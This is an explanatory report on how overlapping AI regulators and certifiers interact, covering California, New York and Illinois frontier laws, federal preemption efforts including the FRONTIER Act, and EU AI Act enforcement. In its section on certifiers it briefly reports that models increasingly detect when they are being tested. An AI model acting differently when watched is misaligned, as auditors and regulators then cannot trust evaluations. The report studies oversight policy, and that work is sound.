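# How overlapping AI regulators and rival certifiers coordinate

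## How one AI model comes under several authorities

AI regulation overlaps when several authorities have power over the same AI developer or model. Most of them are regulators, meaning public bodies that can make or enforce binding rules. Some are private auditors whose findings a developer cannot safely ignore. The overlap arises because each law's reach depends on a different fact, such as where the users live, how much computing went into training, or whether the training data contained personal details. Legislatures wrote these laws separately, and no single body oversees all the authorities that apply them. One law may override another, one authority may take the lead for the rest, or one may accept another's tests in place of its own. Often there is no such arrangement, and the cases proceed in parallel.

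### A Californian developer and its overseers

A hypothetical developer has its headquarters in California, earns $6 billion in annual revenue and has spent just over $10 billion on AI in the past three years. It trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold that several US laws and bills use to define a "frontier model", and sells access to it in the United States and the European Union.

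California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the developer to publish a safety framework. The developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework, carries a penalty of up to $1 million, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

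Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. On that reading, the laws cover practically every major developer in the world, and a developer could not avoid them by moving its headquarters to Texas. Illinois and New York bar private lawsuits under these laws, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, which limits who can sue.

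In Europe the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, oversees the model's developer. Data protection authorities enforce privacy law separately. In 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about a month.

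The US federal government has so far kept its dealings with frontier models voluntary. An executive order, for example, set up voluntary agency reviews of new models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 and the source of the example's odd figures, would go much further. Its top tier of duties would apply to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, has since been reworking the text, so the July terms may not last.

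| Body | What triggers its power | What it can demand | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general, with the Office of Emergency Services | Training above 10^26 operations; users in the state | Safety framework, incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York and Illinois attorneys general | The same | Similar documents; in Illinois also a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Civil action by the attorney general |
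| EU AI Office | Sale in the EU; heavier duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation, evaluations, access to the model | Withdrawal from the EU market; fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| National data protection authority in the EU | Personal data of people in the EU | Records and explanations of data use | Ban on the processing; fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Deception of consumers, or unfair harm to them | Documents and testimony | Order to end the practice |
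| Sector regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration | Sale for a medical purpose | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | Exclusion from that market |
| Outside auditor | State law, or a buyer's contract | Access to records and staff | An adverse report |
| US Secretary of Commerce, if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk from a frontier model | Proof that the developer has met the conditions for lifting an order | Suspension of development, deployment or internal use; up to $10 million per violation per day |

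These sanctions differ widely for a company with $6 billion in annual revenue. California's cap on a single violation is one six-thousandth of that revenue, although several violations would add up. The European caps are $180 million under the AI Act and $240 million under privacy law. The bill's penalty for defying an emergency order would exceed $240 million on the twenty-fifth day. A developer that ranks its regulators by the maximum penalties they can impose will probably not put its home state first.

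### Regulators, certifiers and the bodies that approve certifiers

The auditor in the table is a certifier. It examines a developer or a model and issues a finding that others rely on, but it cannot write rules or impose fines. A body that accredits or licenses certifiers may oversee it, assessing the certifier but not the model.

The FRONTIER bill contains all of these roles. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that would assess the largest developers. If an IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who would decide whether to order a halt. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this design, stresses that the government could also revoke the licence of an IVO whose work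 "does not hold up in the field".

A private certificate has no legal force of its own, but it can gain "quasi-coercive power," meaning that it binds developers almost as a law would. Suppose a hospital group's purchasing contracts require a clean audit for any AI model it buys. A developer that refuses loses one customer. Then the hospitals' insurer asks for the same audit, and other insurers copy the clause because that is cheaper than examining models themselves. Eventually a regulator begins to treat the audit as evidence of due care. By then the developer can't do business without a clean audit, even though no legislature has required one.

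Legislation can link a private auditor's findings more directly to government enforcement. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois will require large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the statute also sets detailed requirements for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. The auditor cannot fine anyone, but an unfavorable report could give the attorney general most of what is needed for a case.

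A certificate matters because buyers or legislators require it, and it's a little worrying that they may do so well before the tests are good enough to justify it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, that no standardised external audits exist for developers' safety frameworks and that models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. At a panel in December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argued that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

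### Duplication, divergence and contradiction

Some overlaps cause serious problems, but duplication, where two authorities want the same thing, is a minor one. Once New York's law takes effect in January 2027, the example developer would have to report a serious incident to both California and New York, with much the same content in each report. This takes staff time but does little other harm, and authorities can fix it by sharing the reports they receive. SB 53 already lets California share incident reports with the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, but that permission does not excuse the developer from filing twice.

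Divergence means that the rules differ but a developer can still obey them all. New York's law allows 72 hours for an incident report and California's allows 15 days, so the developer works to the shorter deadline. Compute thresholds also diverge, with the EU's set at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American 10^26. The example model exceeds both thresholds, so the gap doesn't affect it, but a smaller model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be a systemic-risk model under EU law and not a frontier model under California's.

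The money thresholds are messier. According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois counts a frontier developer as "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The FRONTIER bill sets its "large" tier at revenue above $50 million plus at least $1 billion of AI spending. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would be large only under the bill, while a company with $600 million in revenue and $500 million in AI spending would be large only in Illinois. Neither threshold is stricter for every company, so "follow the stricter law" is poor advice unless it specifies which company it applies to.

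The thresholds will also change over time. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must review the state's definition of a frontier model by January 2027 and every year after that. The FRONTIER bill would let the Under Secretary raise the federal thresholds by rule. Developers now improve models by using more computing when the model answers, as Bengio and colleagues observe. Thresholds based on training miss this, which is a good reason to revise them, but California and the federal government may well revise theirs in different directions.

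Two rules contradict each other when obeying one breaks the other. At the December panel, Schruers said that some US online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the collection or retention of the personal information needed to do so. The worry is fair, but Keith's account of it doesn't identify the statutes involved. If a law forbids only retention, a company can check an identity document and then delete it, but a ban on collection would rule this out, at least for checks that rely on documents. Schruers also represents the companies that would have to comply, so one would want to compare the two texts before counting this as a true contradiction.

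Even when two states' rules truly conflict, a service may be able to comply by treating users in each state differently or by withdrawing from one of them (Schruers expects some small firms to withdraw). Developers cannot do this with training, because they train a model once for everybody. Contradictory rules about training would therefore be much more serious than contradictory rules about sign-up pages. The current frontier laws seem unlikely to create such contradictions, because they mostly require documents, and Skadden notes that the Illinois act generally tracks the California and New York laws.

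### One approval or every approval

When several bodies can each approve or refuse, the result depends on whether the developer needs approval from just one of them or from all of them. If it needs approval from all of them, a single refusal stops it.

If a developer needs only one body's approval, the most lenient body sets the standard in practice. Developers have a reason to seek it out, and dangerous models are approved more often. If the developer needs every body's approval, the strictest body sets the standard and the slowest determines when approval is complete. Safe models are then blocked or delayed more often, and each body gains a veto it can use for its own purposes.

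Apart from regulators of particular sectors, such as medicine, none of the public bodies in the table has to approve the model before it goes on sale. Several can penalise the example developer afterwards, and some can take the model off their market, so in effect the developer needs the continuing tolerance of all of them. Each refusal applies only in that body's own territory, so an Italian order has no force in Ohio. The bill, by contrast, would require a very large developer to retain one of several competing IVOs, and one favourable assessment would be enough. The combined arrangement is strict across governments and lenient across certifiers, and nobody seems to have chosen it deliberately.

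### Whether overlap is worth having

The best argument for overlap is that a second examiner can catch what the first one missed. If two reviewers each overlook one dangerous model in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both overlook only one in twenty-five. There is some reason to expect AI examiners to miss different things, since Bengio and colleagues report that the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have and which tools the model can use. But the two reviews must be separate to give this benefit, and two regulators who read the same test report from the developer are in effect relying on a single check.

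Overlap may also let states experiment. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the December panel that the states are "laboratories of democracy" whose trials give Congress something to build on. That seems right for many kinds of AI law, but the argument is weaker for frontier laws because an experiment needs a control group. Only Illinois requires audits, but the developers that will undergo them are also regulated by California and New York. If audits make those companies safer, they will be safer in every state, so comparing states won't reveal the effect. Researchers could still compare the years before and after 2028, but other changes in AI could also explain any difference.

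Consent is another reason to divide authority, since people in one place may want protections that people elsewhere do not. Fiefia would leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Between countries, the same concern is about sovereignty. Bengio and colleagues list the drawbacks of close international coordination as lost sovereignty, less regulatory experiment and long negotiations among governments with different priorities. They also list the drawbacks of not coordinating, without saying which set is greater: firms relocate to escape strict rules, some governments lack the capacity to enforce anything, and incompatible standards split markets or weaken safety measures.

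Overlap does cost money, but the amount is badly measured. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed speed-up in AI adoption, so the figure is a poor measure of compliance costs. Schruers's concern for small businesses is more persuasive when applied to general AI laws. It hardly applies to the frontier laws, whose heavier duties start at hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

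The claim that companies are confused is easier to believe. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a study with funding from Google's charitable arm, describes companies that do not know which standards to follow or which checking firms to hire, and cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards. This uncertainty can delay careful companies without slowing careless ones.

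Overlapping authorities can also leave gaps, since each may assume that another is watching. Suppose the example developer never sells a model and uses it only in its own offices, perhaps to write code for the next model. Most of the triggers in the table are then missing, because there is no sale, no outside user and no harmed consumer. California is an exception. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the statute's text in Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*. The FRONTIER bill would add a federal authority with the power to suspend internal use.

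## When national law overrides state law

Congress could remove much of the overlap among state AI laws with a single clause in a federal statute. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress and the White House have tried several times since 2025 to preempt state AI laws, but by December 2026 none of these attempts had produced a statute. California, New York and Illinois still have their frontier AI laws.

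### How federal law displaces state law

Congress overrides state law most directly through express preemption, in which it specifies in a statute which state laws are displaced. Courts then have to work out what the wording covers.

Judges can also find preemption where Congress wrote nothing about it. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law would defeat the purpose of the federal one. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court applied the second test to block a lawsuit that faulted Honda for selling a car without a driver's airbag. Honda could have installed one without breaking any federal rule, but the federal standard deliberately gave carmakers a choice of restraints, and the lawsuit would have taken that choice away.

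Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so complete that states cannot add any rules, even ones that agree with federal law. Federal law already required immigrants to carry their registration papers when Arizona made it a state crime not to. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in 2012.

Neither doctrine is much help in challenging a state frontier AI law today, because there is no federal statute on frontier models for it to conflict with.

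A president can't override state law with an executive order, which only instructs federal officials. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not make Texas set aside its own rules of criminal procedure, even to honor an international court's judgment. Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given them the authority. A policy statement has less force than a regulation because it only announces how the agency reads the law. The Food and Drug Administration once claimed, in the introduction to a labeling rule, that its approval of a drug's label overrode state lawsuits about the warnings. The Court gave that claim no weight in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

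When Congress does preempt state law, it can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor. The Federal Meat Inspection Act sets a ceiling by barring states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, and in 2012 the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down California's stricter rules on pigs that cannot walk. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for reporting AI incidents, New York could keep its stricter 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

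### What the three state laws require

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and called it the nation's first frontier AI safety law, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely resemble it. All three use the 10^26 threshold and reserve their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under the New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

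SB 53 and RAISE both require large developers to publish a safety framework and every frontier developer to post a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

New York's law was originally less like California's. The legislature repealed the text it had enacted in 2025 and replaced it with a new article, as the amending bill published by the New York State Senate shows. The final law omits the third-party audit and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts, and its fines are lower than those in the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

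The remaining differences between the state laws are mostly in reporting deadlines, fines and oversight. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both states cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, but for each later violation New York's cap rises to $3 million and California's stays the same. A developer that missed five reports could therefore owe California $5 million and New York $13 million. California protects whistleblowers, and only Illinois will require a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028.

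New York also has more room to change its requirements. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) contains a section on rulemaking authority, so the requirements could grow without another vote in the legislature. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers will pay assessments that fund the oversight.

As the laws stand, a developer can obey all three by meeting the shortest deadline, hiring the auditor that Illinois requires and protecting whistleblowers as California requires, so the patchwork is not very chaotic.

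### Federal attempts since 2025

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, Broadband Breakfast reports. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to preempt state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). President Trump said that month that the country must have "one Federal Standard".

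President Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their money under BEAD, the federal program that pays for broadband networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) specifies that this part is the "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building the networks. Withholding the money puts pressure on a state but does not preempt its law, which remains valid. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* advised companies to assume that the California and New York requirements "remain fully operative".

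The administration also wrote to state lawmakers directly. Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah, HB 286, would have applied to developers above the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. The largest would have had to publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days and, if they ran popular chatbots that minors could foreseeably reach, also publish a child protection plan. On February 12, 2026, a White House office told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but Republicans run Utah's legislature and may not have wanted to oppose a Republican president.

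Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, which is based on giving people notice, on May 14, 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, so they were probably not the only cause. They also left no precedent that would help predict the outcome of a suit against SB 53.

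In March 2026 the White House set out the AI legislation it wanted from Congress. Its framework describes AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would also stop states from penalizing developers for what third parties do with their models, but it would let states enforce general child-protection laws.

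On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." Colorado had replaced that law seven weeks earlier. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The FTC did ask for comments, which the Food and Drug Administration had not done before making its claim about drug labels. That is better procedure, but comments cannot supply authority that Congress never granted, and in *Wyeth* the Court declined to credit an agency's mere assertion of preemption.

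Congress returned to the subject in June 2026 with a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft paired duties for frontier developers with a three-year limit on state laws (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the limit could displace all three state frontier laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it "net-negative as written" because its preemption was so sweeping. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a federal maximum.

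Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23.

### What section 9 would displace

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification (including any requirement to obtain approval before training or releasing a model), or the reporting of incidents to government. These are the main subjects of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The bill also borrows from the California law it would displace. Its definition of catastrophic risk opens with the same words as the California definition reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

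States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for people and companies that use AI, their protections for minors, and control over what their own governments buy. California could therefore refuse to buy any model whose developer does not publish a safety framework, and it is a large enough customer that this would put some pressure on developers to publish one. Whistleblower rules also fall outside the three subjects, so California's would probably survive.

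More oddly, section 9 stops a state from requiring a developer to report on a dangerous model, but does not expressly stop the state from banning the model's release. A developer would surely argue conflict preemption against such a ban, because Congress had given the Secretary of Commerce the power to halt models. The developer might well win, but a court would have to infer a restriction that the clause does not state.

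The clause would block new state incident-reporting rules even for some developers that the bill does not require to report. Its definition of a developer covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum amount of computing. This makes little difference for disclosure and auditing, because those parts of the clause concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by reference to frontier models. But the part on incident reporting covers safety and security incidents involving any "AI model". If a company trained a model with 10^25 operations and thieves copied its weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), the company would be too small to owe a federal report, and a new state law could not require one. Congress could close this gap by limiting the incident-reporting part to frontier developers.

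Broadband Breakfast raises a related worry that a broad reading of "developer" could undermine the exceptions for privacy and civil rights law, though this seems overstated for most such laws. A bank that trains its own fraud-detection model, for example, would count as a developer, and the exception for rules on AI use does not protect obligations on developers about training or evaluation. But losing an exception matters only if section 9(b) applies to the law, and a requirement to test for racial bias does not concern catastrophic risk.

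### Whether "new" includes laws already in force

The bill would bar "new" obligations, and neither its definitions nor section 9 explains the word. At least three readings are possible.

| Meaning of "new" | The three state laws as they stand | A Utah law passed after the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted after the federal Act | They survive, but states cannot add to them | Barred |
| Additional to the federal duties | Parts that match federal law survive; stricter parts fall | Barred where it goes beyond federal law |
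| Any state obligation in the three subjects | They fall | Barred |

The ordinary meaning of "new" favors the first reading, because a duty that California imposed in 2025 is not new in 2027. The verb "enforce" does not settle which reading is right, because even under the first, Congress would need that verb to stop a state from enforcing a law it passed in defiance of the ban.

The sponsors, however, meant the clause to override existing laws. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes it as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples. All three were already law or close to it, so it would be strange for a clause aimed at them to spare them. Courts sometimes consult such summaries when a text is ambiguous, but they give far more weight to the words that Congress voted on. The summary is also arguably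 consistent with a freeze, which would stop the three states from extending their laws and other states from copying them.

It may be unwise to rely too heavily on the adjective "new" in this bill until a committee has marked up the text. Several provisions refer to lettered subsections in the definitions, but those subsections are numbered, so the drafters had evidently not finished correcting the bill.

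Even the first reading leaves hard cases. Illinois enacted its audit requirement before any federal Act, but no developer will need an audit until 2028. New York's regulators could write a rule in 2027 that creates a new obligation under an existing statute. California's yearly review of its frontier-model definition could impose duties on a company that had none before. In each case, a court would have to decide whether the obligation dates from the statute, the rule or the day it first applies to somebody.

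Judges would have to answer these questions because the bill appoints nobody else to do so. A developer could sue to block a state law, or wait for the attorney general to seek a penalty and then argue preemption as a defense. California, New York and Illinois are in three different federal appeals circuits, whose courts could disagree until the Supreme Court stepped in. For a year or two, courts might interpret the same word as protecting one state's law but not another's.

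Section 9 has no delayed start, but developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish the federal framework and undergo the first federal audit. If the clause does reach existing laws, state duties could end months before their federal counterparts begin. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, praised the bill but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until the replacements are ready, a request that seems easy to grant.

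Section 9 as introduced also has no expiry date. At the December panel, Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision, which Keith attributes to the FRONTIER bill, but that limit came from the June draft. Fiefia's complaint that "three years is a lifetime in AI" applies even more strongly to a ban with no expiry date.

### Who would judge a "more protective" law

Trahan has since proposed reversing the clause. Her new summary, released on November 19, 2026, calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal Act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues cite Politico's report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, and that Obernolte has not endorsed the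 changes.

A federal floor that allows stricter state laws is easy to apply when the laws differ in one respect, as with the minimum wage, but frontier AI laws differ in several. Suppose federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, with a fine of $1 million a day, and a state gave them 24 hours, with a single fine of $100,000. The state's deadline would be stricter but its penalty weaker. A judge who compares the laws provision by provision would keep the state's deadline, while a judge who weighs each law as a whole might strike it down.

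Congress has used different methods to decide which state rules survive federal law. The federal health privacy rule keeps state provisions that are "more stringent" and defines that term to include, for instance, giving patients greater access to their own records. Courts apply the definition when somebody sues. Under the Clean Air Act, California decides whether its vehicle standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency must then grant a waiver unless it finds specific faults. Companies learn whether the state standards apply before they have to comply, but the waiver process also gives the federal government a way to block those standards. In June 2025, Trump signed resolutions that canceled three of California's waivers.

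The health privacy approach looks better for frontier AI, because deadlines, audits and published documents are easy to compare one at a time. It would need a list of what counts as more protective, and some items would be contentious. For example, a state rule requiring developers to publish more test results might help both outside researchers and people who want to misuse the model.

The national minimum standard would not, however, give the industry a single set of rules. Developers would still have to follow the strictest surviving provision from each state, roughly as they do now.

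### The bill in the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party, but has not yet advanced. As of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees on July 23, with no hearing. The accounts from late November describe a rewrite in Trahan's office and mention no committee vote.

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it under a new number. Trahan could then propose the floor in a new bill, with or without Obernolte.

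Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is more than enough to pass a floor in the House, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, assuming they keep the filibuster. Trump could veto the bill, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everybody votes. A bill that protects strict state laws would therefore need the support of either Trump, who has spent a year attacking those laws, or several dozen Republicans in Congress.

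A federal ceiling on state AI laws faces the opposite obstacle, since Democrats control which bills come to a vote. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argued in June that preemption would require bipartisan compromise, and the election has strengthened that argument. Fiefia and Alan Butler, EPIC's president, told the December panel they did not expect a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be very comprehensive.

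The number of state laws will probably grow. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in the primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, plans to reintroduce his bill.

### The argument over one rulebook

The industry's best argument is that companies can manage three similar state laws but might not be able to manage fifty if more states legislate, particularly if states define the same AI products differently, as Schruers fears. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Rep. Jay Obernolte makes the same argument for his bill. His office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents it as a uniform standard that would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations."

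The estimate by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, does not add much to this, since nearly all of the $600 billion saving is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Wagener reasons that state laws slow adoption, which lowers productivity and therefore tax revenue, but the assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own. If state laws slow adoption by half as much as he assumes, the extra revenue shrinks by about half. The other $39 billion or so of the saving comes to less than $4 billion a year.

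The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. Wagener published it in November 2025, before New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws, so at most one of the 131 laws he counted was a frontier-safety statute. Section 9 would probably remove only a small share of the cost of state AI regulation, whatever the total is.

State legislators object mainly to losing the power to respond. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the earlier draft, warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". That prediction looks sound, given how much depends on the word "new" in the later bill. But Fiefia's position is closer to the FRONTIER Act than his criticism suggests. Section 9 covers the catastrophic risks that he would leave to the federal government, and its exceptions preserve the child-safety rules that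 he wants states to keep. The act would still bar the core of his own bill in Utah. He seems to want states to act on catastrophic risk until Congress does, which is a reasonable position and an argument for delaying preemption.

Butler proposes that Congress address the patchwork of state laws by matching the strongest protections that states have adopted, leaving direct contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption. Such a law might combine New York's deadline with Illinois's audits and California's whistleblower protections. Schruers told the same panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question is whether the country has a harmonized approach. Butler's proposal would do much to harmonize the rules, since states would have less reason to legislate again. If CCIA still opposed it, that would suggest that its members object more to the strictness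 of the rules than to the differences between them.

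## How the European Union divides the work among regulators

The European Union has largely avoided the American argument over preemption because its AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, and national parliaments cannot add their own restrictions on AI unless the Act lets them. The European Commission enforces part of the Act, and national authorities enforce the rest. In July 2026 the EU gave the Commission a larger share of the enforcement.

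### Models, systems and their supervisors

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A general-purpose model is a trained network that can do many kinds of task. A system is a product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and may run on another company's model. The company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market is its "provider", and an organisation that uses a system in its work is a "deployer".

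Only the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It has had the power to enforce the rules for them since August 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

National market surveillance authorities, the EU's term for bodies that police products already on sale, supervise most AI systems. Which authority is responsible depends on the sector. Under the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 74*, the authority that checks a toy or a medical device for safety normally also checks any high-risk AI inside it. A bank's financial supervisor covers the high-risk AI used in the bank's financial services. For AI in policing, border control and the courts, member states must choose a data protection authority or a body that meets the same legal conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor,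 which already oversees privacy inside the EU's own institutions, also supervises their use of AI.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, cannot fine anyone under the Act, but they can obtain a company's documents through the market surveillance authority. The European AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, only advises and coordinates, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The Board can recommend that two authorities interpret a rule the same way, but it cannot require them to.

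### One chatbot under the Act

The hypothetical Californian developer sells a chatbot in the EU and built the model it runs on. The AI Office supervises the model. The developer must keep technical documentation for the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Because training the model took more than 10^25 operations, the developer must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

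The chatbot must tell people they are talking to a machine. The AI Office enforces this rule too, because one company made both the model and the chatbot. No national authority can open its own case against the developer under the Act.

Suppose a user in Vienna finds that the chatbot sometimes claims to be human. She can complain through the AI Office's online tool, though not anonymously, and the Office can forward the complaint to a national authority, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The tool does not accept complaints about the duties on general-purpose models, so she could not use it to argue that the summary of training data lacks detail. Companies that build products on the model can complain about those duties through a separate channel. The developer's own staff and contractors can report problems anonymously.

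If the user goes to an Austrian authority instead, that authority can only refer the matter to the AI Office. It must send a reasoned request through Austria's single point of contact, which handles the country's dealings with Brussels on the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then gives the AI Office up to four months to reply that it intends to act or to explain why it will not.

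If the AI Office opens an investigation, it can enter the developer's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. National authorities must help, and can call the police if the company resists. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

The Office must send the developer its preliminary findings before deciding. The developer can offer commitments, which the Office can make binding instead of ruling against the company. Otherwise, the Office can order changes and impose a fine. If the developer ignores the order, the Office can add a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with $6 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is about $820,000 a day, far below the $10 million a day in the American FRONTIER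 bill. The Office must notify the Austrian authority before it takes the chatbot off the Austrian market, but Austria cannot veto the removal.

Small changes to the example lead to a different supervisor:

| Change to the example | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Another company in the developer's corporate group provides the chatbot | AI Office |
| An unrelated start-up in Lyon builds the chatbot on the developer's model | French authority for the chatbot, AI Office for the model |
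| A Madrid advertising agency uses the chatbot to make a deepfake and does not label it | Spanish authority, for the agency's conduct |
| A very large online platform builds the chatbot into its service | AI Office |
| The developer builds the chatbot into a medical device | National authority for medical devices |
| The European Parliament's staff use the chatbot | European Data Protection Supervisor, for the Parliament's use |

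The Lyon start-up is probably the most awkward case. Its chatbot might look and behave exactly like the developer's own, yet a different authority would supervise it. If the fault lies in the model, only the AI Office can act against the developer. The French authority can ask the AI Office for information about the model, and the start-up can file a complaint with the Commission.

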